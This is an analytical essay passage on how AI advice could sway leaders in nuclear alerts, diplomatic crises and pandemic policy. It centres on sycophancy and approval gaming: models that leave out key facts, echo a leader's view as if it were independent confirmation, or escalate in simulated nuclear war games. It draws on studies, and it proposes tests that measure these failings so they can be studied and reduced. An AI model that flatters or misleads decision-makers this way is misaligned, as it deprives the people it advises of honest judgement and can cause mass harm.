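Suppose that the warning officers, the commanders in the conference and the president's advisers would each, as a group, miss one false alarm in 20. If the three groups judge independently, one false alarm in 8,000 gets past them all. But if they all work from the same summary, and one summary in 50 leaves out the fact that would have exposed the mistake, about one false alarm in 50 gets past them all, 160 times as many. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why adding more people to the conference helps so little if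 everyone relies on the same summary.

When time is short, it is harder to avoid relying on the shared page. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that operators may lack both the time and the information to challenge a neural network's mistake. Experience may not help either, since in the simulated nuclear alert described earlier, an adviser with a good record more than tripled the share of people who launched. Defense One (2026) reported a Wharton finding that people follow a language model's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". If the president has sole authority to order a launch, nobody with different information can refuse, so a misreading by the president alone could lead to a launch.

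These weaknesses reinforce one another. A persuasive summary is a smaller problem when officials have an hour, because somebody will probably phone the radar site. A short deadline would be less dangerous if a second official, briefed separately, had to agree. A language model that saves reading time is most attractive when there is no time for either check.

### Accurate information and bad decisions

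A catastrophe might happen even without a false report. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present AI systems could contribute to one by worsening ordinary human weaknesses, even while people formally remain in charge. The main weakness they describe is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of people who suffer.

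In one survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner and without further American troop deaths. Some participants could choose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6% supported it. Others could choose one that would kill 2 million, 20 times as many, and 27.6% supported it. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40% because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison.

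Every figure the participants received was clear and correct within the story. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate AI cannot by itself ensure that leaders give suffering its proper weight. The result also bears on approval gaming, though they don't make this connection. If a language model drafts the menu of options, its training will favour menus that officials find useful, and officials may well prefer one with an extreme option that makes the others look reasonable. Such a menu could move the choice towards nuclear use even if every fact in it were correct. The participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, not a president with advisers, so the size of the effect in a real crisis is unknown.

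Leaders could also face this kind of decision without any missile warning. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are seeking "more usable" tactical nuclear weapons for regional wars. Leaders would probably have days to decide whether to use such weapons, and would spend some of that time reading briefings.

Slovic and Lin also imagine a military exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving. An uncertain but worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for something worse. The official is now closer to a dangerous conclusion, even though the system made no error and isn't deceptive. Slovic and Lin want institutional guardrails that protect leaders from their own worst impulses, including when AI adds to the pressure.

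### An unlikely route to war

A fictional scenario about mediocre AI describes an extreme case of the approval problem. A believer in AI takes charge of US military reform and gets advice from a language model to rebuild the nuclear warning system around AI. An AI code checker finds no errors, and the new system does well in more than a million hours of simulated scenarios. The head of the company asks a chatbot ten times whether connecting the system to the launch controls is a good idea, and receives detailed reports that nothing can go wrong. A few months later, the system mistakes a mass of escaped balloons for incoming missiles and starts a nuclear war.

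The scenario's author thinks it very unlikely, and several steps are hard to believe. Connecting warning systems directly to launch would break the commitment that nuclear governments find easiest to make. Balloons have no rocket plume and don't move like missiles, so satellites and radars would both have to mistake them for missiles at the same time, an error that ordinary software could catch. The scenario also requires that the experts who might object have lost their jobs or their influence, and that AI stays clumsy for years while nearly everyone thinks it brilliant. AI has since become much more capable than it is in the scenario.

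It is easier to believe that a warning was approved than that a launch took place. Ten answers from a chatbot to the same question share a common source, so treating them as independent repeats the mistake of counting four command posts as four witnesses. Even a million simulated hours without a failure would leave an upper bound of three failures per million hours, or about one every 38 years. That rate might be acceptable for a system that wakes an officer, but not for one that fires missiles.

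AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching weapons has distracted researchers and policymakers from more realistic threats. This is a fair criticism of the balloon story, but it doesn't address the worry about briefings, in which a person gives the order.

### Human control and the value of delay

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan welcomes the agreement but notes that it isn't binding, and fears that it draws attention away from AI's influence on the information leaders receive. In a 2022 working paper, the United States, Britain and France had gone further, promising human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. A draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI contained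 similar language, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

US law takes much the same approach. Congress declared in its December 2024 defence policy act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human action. An officer who signs a model's summary without checking it would satisfy that principle. Jon Wolfsthal, then director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, told Politico that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on whether and how to bring AI into nuclear command, according to Futurism. A senior official told Politico that the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons.

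Military leaders mostly want AI for its speed. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority. One panellist at the 2026 roundtable argued instead that responding slowly to a possible escalation can calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy through human channels. The Federation of American Scientists' policy options include avoiding designs that automatically shorten deliberation, testing people and AI together, and requiring new review before a tool built for a support task takes on a more sensitive one.

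The panellist's point depends on which step gets faster. A classifier that rules out a false track two minutes sooner gives the president two more minutes to think. The president also gains two minutes if a model writes the briefing that much sooner, unless an officer would have used that time to call the radar site.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, questions what meaningful human control means when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments or need AI just to keep up. It calls on every nuclear-armed country to hold fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident or without authority, and to include AI in them. Reviewers have traditionally assumed that engineers can test a system adequately and that it will then behave as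 designed. Shanahan proposes a more modest rule that officials could adopt immediately, requiring analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would give commanders a reason to ask which sensor a claim came from.

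## Advice to leaders during a crisis

Leaders in most international crises have hours or days to decide, and they spend much of that time asking for advice. Given a day, staff can check a model's claims against the underlying intelligence, which removes much of the danger of a six-minute warning. But staff can't check an opponent's intentions in the same way, and the president has usually formed an opinion about those intentions before asking.

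Some leaders already consult chatbots about their work. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) reports that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, often uses tools such as ChatGPT for a "second opinion", asking what others have done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. In DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*, Major General William Taylor, then acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, said that "Chat and I are really close lately". He described weekly reports, supply forecasts and an effort to build models that help with personal decisions, but did not mention using AI for orders in battle. In Axios's *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies war at King's College London, said that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that chatbots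 already shape human strategists' discussions.

### How a preference comes back as a second opinion

Suppose a neighbouring state has massed troops on the border, and a president types, "They're obviously bluffing. Give me options for calling it." The model can please the president without flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several quiet forms of sycophancy that would fit here. The model might omit that the neighbour has moved field hospitals forward. It might match the president's certainty when the evidence supports much less, or use balanced-sounding language that still leads to the conclusion the president wanted. It might also defer to the president's judgement when it should object. An aide who checked every sentence of the answer might find nothing false.

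The president may then mistake the answer for independent confirmation. Suppose the president is 60% sure that it is a bluff, and an independent adviser who is right about such questions 80% of the time agrees. The president can reasonably become about 86% sure. Now suppose a model repeats the president's view half the time and is otherwise as accurate as the adviser. It agrees in 90% of cases where the president is right and 60% of cases where the president is wrong, so its agreement should raise the president's confidence only to about 69%.

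In 100 such decisions, the president starts out wrong in 40. The independent adviser fails to object in 8 of those, and the model fails to object in 24. When the model does object, its objection carries as much weight as the adviser's, because the model's echoing of the president only produces agreement.

A model can work towards the president's goals without being sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses the term only when the user signals a view, the model moves towards it, and the model loses its independent judgement as a result. A president may decide that saving an alliance is worth a trade war. A model that plans accordingly is doing its job, unless the president's decision also makes its forecasts about the trade war more optimistic.

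### Kwik's "digital yes-men" and the PLA Daily

In *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), the international lawyer Jonathan Kwik examines this problem in models that help armed forces with targeting and other planning. The Asser Institute, the research centre where he works, gives two causes in its summary, also titled *Digital yes-men* (2025). Models learn first from human language, which tends to affirm and avoid confrontation, and then from ratings that favour agreement. In the institute's example, a model tells an officer that a military objective is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing.

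Kwik expects a sycophantic system to worsen officers' existing biases in the short term and to lead the whole organisation to trust it too much in the long term. Developers could train models on exchanges that challenge a mistaken assumption, and penalise wrong answers that conform to the user's view. Kwik thinks they can never remove sycophancy completely at the design stage, so officers should also learn to recognise it and to avoid wording that invites it. Armed forces would need further tools and procedures to limit the damage when design and training both fail.

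The article is theoretical and presents itself as an initial perspective, so it does not estimate how often military models behave this way. Its technical remedy is better suited to questions where someone can check the answer and penalise a wrong one, such as whether the building was empty. It is less suited to advice about an invasion, because nobody can score advice that may have prevented the invasion.

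In June 2026 the Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, also called the tendency of AI models to cater to their users a "severe threat" to operations. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the newspaper blamed training mechanisms and human feedback loops. It warned that such models could distort assessments and ignore alternatives to confirm choices commanders had already made, making miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely.

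In April, the South China Morning Post reported on a *PLA Daily* commentary that called AI a "core engine" of change in warfare and its rapid adoption "inevitable", so the newspaper was not arguing against military AI. The US think tank FPRI (2025) describes how China's armed forces use AI-based war games and planning tools to make up for their lack of combat experience. Officers who have never fought have less experience to check a model's advice against.

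### Changing only what the user believes

Kwik's advice about wording has some experimental support. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model gave sycophantic agreement 93% of the time with a casual framing, 5% with a neutral framing and 2% with an expert framing. The effect is unusually large for this field, and a staff officer can reword a question neutrally in a minute. Rewording can't always hide the leader's view, though, because a request for options to call a bluff reveals that view however formal the language.

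A leader's rank might make a model more likely to give in, but the evidence conflicts. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that an unsupported opinion led models to agree with a false belief 63.7% of the time on average. The rate changed by at most 4.4 points for any model when users claimed to be advanced rather than beginners. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that when a user pushed back against an answer, models generally yielded more often to a field expert. With GPT-5.4, the extra yielding seems to have been concentrated on questions where the model was already uncertain, as models nearly always are about an opponent's intentions.

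A medical diagnosis is a closer parallel to a leader's working theory, because a wrong one can be more or less plausible. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested models playing a clinician against a patient who pressed a mistaken belief for three turns. Models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of cases overall, and in 32.1% when it resembled the correct one. In those close cases, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the patient's diagnosis only 15.7% of the time but changed its own leading diagnosis 41.5% of the time, so it often dropped its first answer under pressure without accepting the patient's. If the same holds for policy, a model is more likely to confirm a leader's mistake when it sounds sensible than when it is absurd, and staff are also less likely to question it.

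### An experiment in which agreeable advice helped

While all these experiments measure models' responses, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured the decisions people made after talking to a chatbot. The study gave 1,500 participants decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing a portfolio, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

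The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. On tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Even the more sycophantic chatbot, with a gap of 59 points, didn't drive people further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

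The favoured explanation is that even slanted advice contains information, and people who expect the slant can discount it. The study is the best evidence against the worry about leaders, because it compares a typical model with no model, which is the choice an office faces. Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with the Stanford finding that people rate sycophantic advice more highly, but the Stanford team compared it with a model that deliberately avoided sycophancy. People may prefer about as much agreement as today's products give them.

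However, the result is an average over many people and small stakes. A chatbot could do well on average by improving the decisions of 99 leaders, yet confirm the hundredth in a disastrous one. Participants also became more confident that they had decided well, on both subjective and objective tasks. People who rarely used AI moved less towards the other side, perhaps because they hadn't learned to expect flattery. A head of government who first turns to a chatbot in an emergency would be in the same position.

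### Payne's nuclear crises

War games have produced much more dramatic results, though they are less directly relevant to approval. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put off-the-shelf language models in charge of simulated nations, and several escalated, according to a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

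*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. In 21 games totalling 329 turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in a scenario loosely based on the early Cold War. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The action could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at once, and the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory. A large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15% risk of accidentally escalating by one to three steps.

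At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. In four open-ended games against the other models, it showed restraint and lost every time. In eight games with a deadline, it won six and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. Someone who had tested it as an adviser only in scenarios without a deadline would have thought it cautious. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

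The rules rewarded escalation with territory, and the briefings encouraged it. One briefing warned that backing down would look like strategic weakness, and another said that failure to strike first meant certain destruction. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute the escalation to the training texts instead. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on these texts has seen much less about how leaders back down.

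League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer a third explanation. The two Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysts simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which the AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave that side an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered.

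### Telling escalation from approval gaming

Escalation in a game is not evidence of approval gaming. Payne's models played the leaders themselves, so they had no leader to please. Payne suspects that training on human ratings encouraged restraint. Raters reward diplomatic language, which may have made GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline overrode that effect. Panda and Reddie write that Payne's hypothesis is that this training produces escalation, but Payne's paper suggests the reverse. Payne adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the hypothesis. If it is right, approval can also make advice too soft, since a model may recommend patience because raters liked how such advice sounded.

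Models can also have biases that no user asked for. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models recommended force more readily when advising some countries than others. When given two options, no model recommended force to China, India or Russia more than half the time.

Researchers could separate a fixed bias from approval gaming by giving one model the same crisis, facts and country many times and changing only what the leader says. The leader would lean towards force in a third of the runs, lean towards restraint in another third, and give no view in the rest. A model that recommends force in 60% of runs whatever the leader says has an escalatory bias. A model that recommends force in 70% of runs where the leader favours it, 40% where the leader gives no view and 10% where the leader favours restraint is adjusting its advice to the leader. This second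 model recommends force in only 40% of runs overall, so it would look like the calmer adviser in a war game, but it is more likely than the first to tell a leader who wrongly favours force to go ahead.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) includes a similar test. A model analyses an international conflict for users who differ only in nationality, such as one from the aggressor and one from the target. Across 256 pairs of answers, an index from −1 to 1 measures how far the analysis leans towards the user's own country. A version for leaders would vary the user's stated plan as well as their nationality.

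A model's shift towards a leader's view could be reasonable, since presidents know things that models don't. *BASIL* (2025) criticises many sycophancy tests on these grounds, because the user's remark may be valid evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) addresses the problem by attributing the same wrong answer to the user, a neutral third party, an expert or a reference work. If a model shifts further for the president than for an equally well-informed official, the strength of the evidence can't explain the difference. To trace the extra deference to training on approval, researchers would also have to compare the model before and after that training.

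None of this would be expensive. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one fixed model in one scenario, varying whether the model chooses from a menu and whether somebody sets its goal. The leader's stated leaning could be a third variable.

### Human advisers flatter too

Leaders have always had yes-men. In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. Several of President Kennedy's advisers had doubted the plan. Arthur Schlesinger put his objections in a memo but said little in the meetings, and Robert Kennedy told him not to press them because the president had made up his mind. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had said the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote that phrase meant about three in ten, but President Kennedy never received the number.

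The psychologist Irving Janis based his theory of groupthink partly on the Bay of Pigs invasion in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He argued that members of a close-knit group can value agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent, and shield the leader from unwelcome views. Later scholars, including Roderick Kramer, have argued that Kennedy's political worries explain the decision better than the group's wish for harmony.

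*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) connects AI sycophancy to economists' work on career concerns and pandering, in which advisers who care about their reputation lean towards what the client already believes. The pressure to agree grows when disagreement is dangerous. Small Wars Journal's *Why Xi’s Search for Loyalty is Strangling the PLA’s Effectiveness* (2026) argues that the recent purges of Chinese officers put loyalty ahead of the professional autonomy that effective command needs.

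An aide can check whether a model is just agreeing with the president by asking it about the same plan in two separate conversations, presenting it once as the president's idea and once as the opposition's. If the advice changes, the model's agreement is little evidence that the plan is good. This test wouldn't work on a defence minister, who would remember the first conversation and know whose plan it was.

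A minister's wish to please competes with other loyalties. The finance minister worries about the budget, the general about the troops, and either may resign in public. If every ministry drafts its papers with the same model, some of that variety disappears. League and Dawson compare a model's bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which you can't detect by weighing the steak a hundred times.

A model that tends to agree with its users won't necessarily give every office the same answer, however. If the foreign ministry expects a bluff and the defence ministry expects an attack, the model may support both views, and officials who compare the ministries' papers will notice the conflict. The danger is greatest when every office starts from the same mistake, because their papers will then agree and appear to be independent. Opposing governments could also be misled at the same time. One government's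 model might support its belief that the other is bluffing, while the other government's model supports its belief that firmness will work, and no official would see both conversations.

### When later advice can still help

Much advice in a slow crisis is reversible, because a president who receives a bad list of options on Monday can throw it away on Tuesday. When Kennedy learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. Six days later Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which kept a strike possible and gave the Soviet leadership time to answer. By the measure used earlier, the stakes ρ of a single piece of advice on that first day were small as long as he didn't act on it.

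But ρ assumes the later advice is good, and a developer is unlikely to retrain a model during a week-long crisis, especially if the conversations are on a classified network. If the leader's questions contain the same assumption each time, asking again may only make the leader more confident. The extra days are useful if they bring in a source that doesn't start from the leader's view, such as new intelligence, an ally's assessment or an official who disagrees.

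How easily a leader can reverse a decision based on bad advice depends on how far they have acted on it. A leader can discard a draft ultimatum without anyone outside the room knowing. Once they have delivered it on television, withdrawing it damages their credibility, and the opponent may already have responded. Leaders can usually cancel sanctions and mobilisations more easily than they can explain them, but mobilised troops can frighten the other side into moving first. Deaths from an air strike are irreversible, and the opponent decides whether the fighting stays limited.

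Advice to wait can also have irreversible results. In the spring of 1941, Stalin believed that Germany would not attack that year. Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, passed on warnings with a note calling them probable British or German disinformation. Several of Golikov's predecessors had been shot. On almost any day that spring, Stalin could have waited and still put the army on alert the next morning. On 22 June, the Germans attacked, and the Soviet air force lost more than a thousand aircraft that day.

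## Pandemic response and the cost of correcting late

A government can reverse a pandemic policy much more easily than an air strike. For example, it can close schools one day and reopen them a month later. But the disease keeps spreading while a mistaken policy is in force, and a new policy can't undo the infections that have already happened. Pandemic decisions are therefore harder to correct than everyday advice, where people can usually repair the harm, but easier to correct than a missile launch, which can't be recalled.

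### What a week costs

Early in an epidemic, each infected person passes the disease to several others, so new infections multiply by about the same factor every day. If new infections double every three days and the government waits a week before acting, they grow by a factor of 2^(7/3), or about five. An outbreak that was causing 1,000 new infections a day would then be causing about 5,000.

Suppose also that every later decision is right, and that new infections fall by 4% a day once the government acts. If it acts at 1,000 infections a day, about 25,000 more people catch the disease before the outbreak dies out. If it waits a week and acts at 5,000 a day, about 125,000 more do, on top of the roughly 16,000 who caught it during that week. It then takes about 40 days of restrictions to bring infections back down to 1,000 a day.

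The harm from one piece of bad advice therefore depends on how soon somebody notices the error. After a day, infections are 26% higher. After a week they are five times as high, after two weeks 25 times, and after three weeks 128 times. In Christiano's low-stakes bound, latency multiplies the harm of one error, so seven bad days do at most seven times the harm of one, but in a growing epidemic they add about 15 times as many daily infections. Growth eventually slows as people become immune or avoid each other, so these multiples apply only to the early weeks.

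### Figures that describe the past

People who become seriously ill with COVID-19 typically reach hospital a week or two after infection, and those who die typically die after about three weeks. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the disease killed about 1% of those infected in England early in the first wave. At that rate, one death suggests that about 100 people caught the disease on a single day three weeks earlier. If daily infections double every three days, about 12,800 people catch it on the day of that death.

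The effects of a good decision also take time to appear in the data. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated when the growth of confirmed cases in England changed. Cases were growing by about 21% a day when voluntary distancing began on 17 March 2020, and growth slowed to about 6% only between 20 and 23 March. Compulsory lockdown took effect on 24 March, but cases did not start to fall until some time between 3 and 7 April. An official who checked the figures after a week of lockdown would have seen cases still rising and could have concluded that the lockdown had failed.

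The curve can keep rising for ten days or more whether or not the policy is working. During that time, an adviser who wants to please can cite it accurately in support of either view.

### The first lockdown in England

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported on these decisions in November 2025. Its chair, the retired judge Baroness Hallett, summed up the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late". In her statement on publication, *Module 2 Report*, she called February 2020 "a lost month". According to the inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, limited testing hid how far the virus had spread, and the health department gave misleading assurances about the country's readiness. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated. On 16 March the government advised people to distance themselves, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown.

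Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that it might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the voluntary measures had come sooner. According to the Inquiry, locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

Knock and colleagues used a model to estimate that 48,600 people died in England's first wave of COVID-19, and that 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400) would have died if the lockdown had started a week earlier. They estimated 132,800 deaths if it had started a week later. In the model, another week of delay would thus have led to about 84,000 more deaths, nearly four times the 23,000 attributed to the week the government lost.

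The Office for Statistics Regulation soon objected, in a letter published as *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the Inquiry's executive summary overstated the certainty of the reduction by saying modelling had "established" it. The regulator had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the calculation moved the voluntary measures a week earlier along with the lockdown, whereas the summary attributed the whole effect to the lockdown. The Inquiry's secretary accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but maintained that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model.

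Other critics went further. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. UnHerd (2025) complained that the Inquiry had ignored peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce deaths at all. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had peaked by 10 April, but the prime minister's advisers had expected a peak around 15 to 20 April. If deaths follow infections by about three weeks, infections may have started falling before the lockdown began.

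Arnold and colleagues used a simpler method and estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths and cut the time needed in lockdown from 69 days to 35. This is only partial confirmation, because they too shifted the timing of both sets of measures together and assumed that the measures caused the changes in growth. There is strong evidence that earlier action of some kind would have saved many lives, since that conclusion depends mainly on how fast cases were growing, but much weaker evidence about how much of the benefit required legal compulsion.

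### What officials would approve of

Testimony to the Inquiry indicates which answers a model would learn to give if officials rated its advice, although chatbots played no part in these decisions.

Andrew Morris, who chaired the Scottish government's advisory group, said that stressing uncertainty went against normal practice in government, where "a single best prediction is often preferred" (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). A forecast of 60,000 hospital admissions is easier to plan with than a range from 20,000 to 200,000, even when the data support only the range. Raters who share this preference for a single number would teach a model to leave the range out.

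They would also find it hard to judge the most important claim in the advice. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his diary in July 2020 that Prime Minister Boris Johnson had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Many people find exponential growth counterintuitive, and to them a draft that calls 1,000 infections a day manageable may seem more sensible than one that warns of 128,000 within three weeks.

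Advisers can also fit their work to what they think officials will accept. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who advised the government, told the Inquiry that modellers were slow to examine lockdowns in detail. He wasn't sure such radical measures were "politically acceptable", so the modellers spent less time on them in early March than they should have. An AI model trained on approval could acquire the same habit if officials had given low ratings to options they thought unrealistic. It might then write a briefing that was accurate about every measure it covered but omitted the one that was needed.

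Waiting for the outcome before rating advice has the same weakness in a pandemic as it does when the advice may have prevented an invasion. If early restrictions work, few people die, so the restrictions look unnecessary and officials may give a low rating to the advice that saved the most lives.

Approval can also favour measures that are too strict. An official who has already decided on closures will welcome the most alarming projection available. In autumn 2020, the government used draft worst-case scenarios as part of its public case for a second lockdown. The modellers had meant the scenarios to show what could happen without countermeasures, not what would happen, but critics later attacked them when the "predictions" failed to come true. The Inquiry found that earlier action might have avoided this lockdown, but that doesn't mean the lockdown was excessive by November. Even so, a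 model rewarded for giving officials useful material would have learned to supply the frightening number without explaining what it meant.

Excessive restrictions also do permanent harm. Hallett says the lockdowns interrupted childhoods, worsened mental health and delayed diagnoses of other illnesses. A tumour that doctors find six months late may no longer be treatable, even once clinics have reopened.

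Whether too much or too little caution is the worse error depends on the stage of the epidemic. Knock and colleagues estimate that starting England's first lockdown a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths. Extending it by two weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December, and ending it two weeks early would have caused about 9,400 additional deaths, though the uncertainty interval for that last figure includes zero. A model that always recommended caution would have given excellent advice in early March and much more debatable advice in May. Someone who had checked only its advice from March might not notice that the later advice was more debatable.

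### Language models in outbreak work

Researchers are now building language models into most stages of outbreak response. *ARIES* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that monitors outbreaks in real time. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) reviews PandemicLLM, a system that combines text and other data to forecast whether hospital admissions in parts of the United States will rise or fall. *EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) presents agents that search the literature, build an epidemic model, run simulations and write up the results as a scientific article.

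*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) tests a system called GABLE on data from an epidemic in France. Language models simulate the public by deciding how much people of different ages mix, a conventional model calculates the resulting infections, and the language models then react to the results. Over four weeks, GABLE forecast the epidemic better than models based on mobility data or on statistics alone. *EpiWorld* (2026) comes closest to advising a government. Its language model proposes policies, tests them in simulated epidemics, and sends its recommendations to public health experts for approval.

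None of these projects set out to measure approval gaming, so they don't show how common it is in outbreak work. The risk probably differs a good deal between them. Hospital admissions eventually show whether PandemicLLM's forecast was right, regardless of how much anyone liked it. Samaei and colleagues had human experts and language models review their system's reports, and a reviewer can mistake a well-written report for a sound analysis. *EpiWorld*'s simulations should expose some bad advice before an expert sees it, but only if the simulated disease behaves like the real one.

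GABLE's simulated public may obey a curfew more faithfully than real people would, because developers train chatbots to be cooperative. The curfew would then look more effective to a minister than it would be in practice, even if the minister never asked a model for its opinion. This is conjecture, and GABLE's good forecasts for France are some evidence against it. But those forecasts cover only what happened, so they don't test its projections for policies that France never tried.

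The test described earlier for crisis advice, which changes only the leader's stated leaning, would also work for pandemic policy. Researchers who ran it on a simulated epidemic would know how the disease spreads, so they could measure the human harm from sycophancy by counting the extra infections caused by each shift in the advice, which few questions of crisis policy allow.

### Second chances and where they run out

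Pandemic policy gives governments many opportunities to correct a mistake. SAGE, the main scientific advisory group for the UK government, met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set up or used their own groups. Johnson also met dissenting scientists in September 2020. A single flattering briefing would have had to compete with advice from all these sources.

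Italy locked down on 9 March 2020, two weeks before the UK, so British officials could watch an epidemic that was further along. Scotland's quick local restrictions that autumn allowed it to avoid a nationwide lockdown at that stage. When the Delta variant emerged in 2021, all four UK governments delayed reopening so that more people could get vaccinated, which the Inquiry regards as a lesson learned.

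Such feedback helps only if leaders use it. Hallett found that the governments repeated many of their early mistakes in late 2020, when they had far better data, and called this "inexcusable". Consultation also delays decisions, though Graham Medley, who co-chaired the government's modelling group, estimated that reaching a consensus added at most two days. When infections double every three days, they rise by about 60% in two days. Hallett still judged the delay worthwhile because specialists from several disciplines had tested the resulting view. However, the minutes left out minority opinions, so ministers who relied on them could miss an objection that would have exposed an error.

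Some decisions are hard to correct afterwards. In spring 2020, hospitals discharged some patients to care homes without testing them. Knock and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 killed about 23% of infected care home residents, and that transmission inside the homes kept rising after the lockdown had reduced it in the rest of the country.

The first days of an outbreak leave even less time to correct a mistake. Suppose health workers can trace and isolate everyone's contacts as long as there are fewer than 1,000 new infections a day. An outbreak that starts with ten a day and doubles every three days passes that limit in about 20 days, roughly when the first deaths appear. Good decisions can still slow the epidemic after that, but tracing alone can no longer contain it. Waiting, which keeps options open in most crises, removes the cheapest option here. Hallett therefore recommends that governments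 act before they have definitive evidence.

Approval favors advice to wait, because most alarming clusters of disease die out by themselves. Suppose 99 out of 100 do. A model that always advises officials to keep watching will look right 99 times, while one that always recommends quarantine will annoy airlines, hospitals and ministers 99 times for no visible benefit. Officials would then have good reason to prefer the first model when the hundredth cluster appears.

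## Control of power grids and other critical infrastructure

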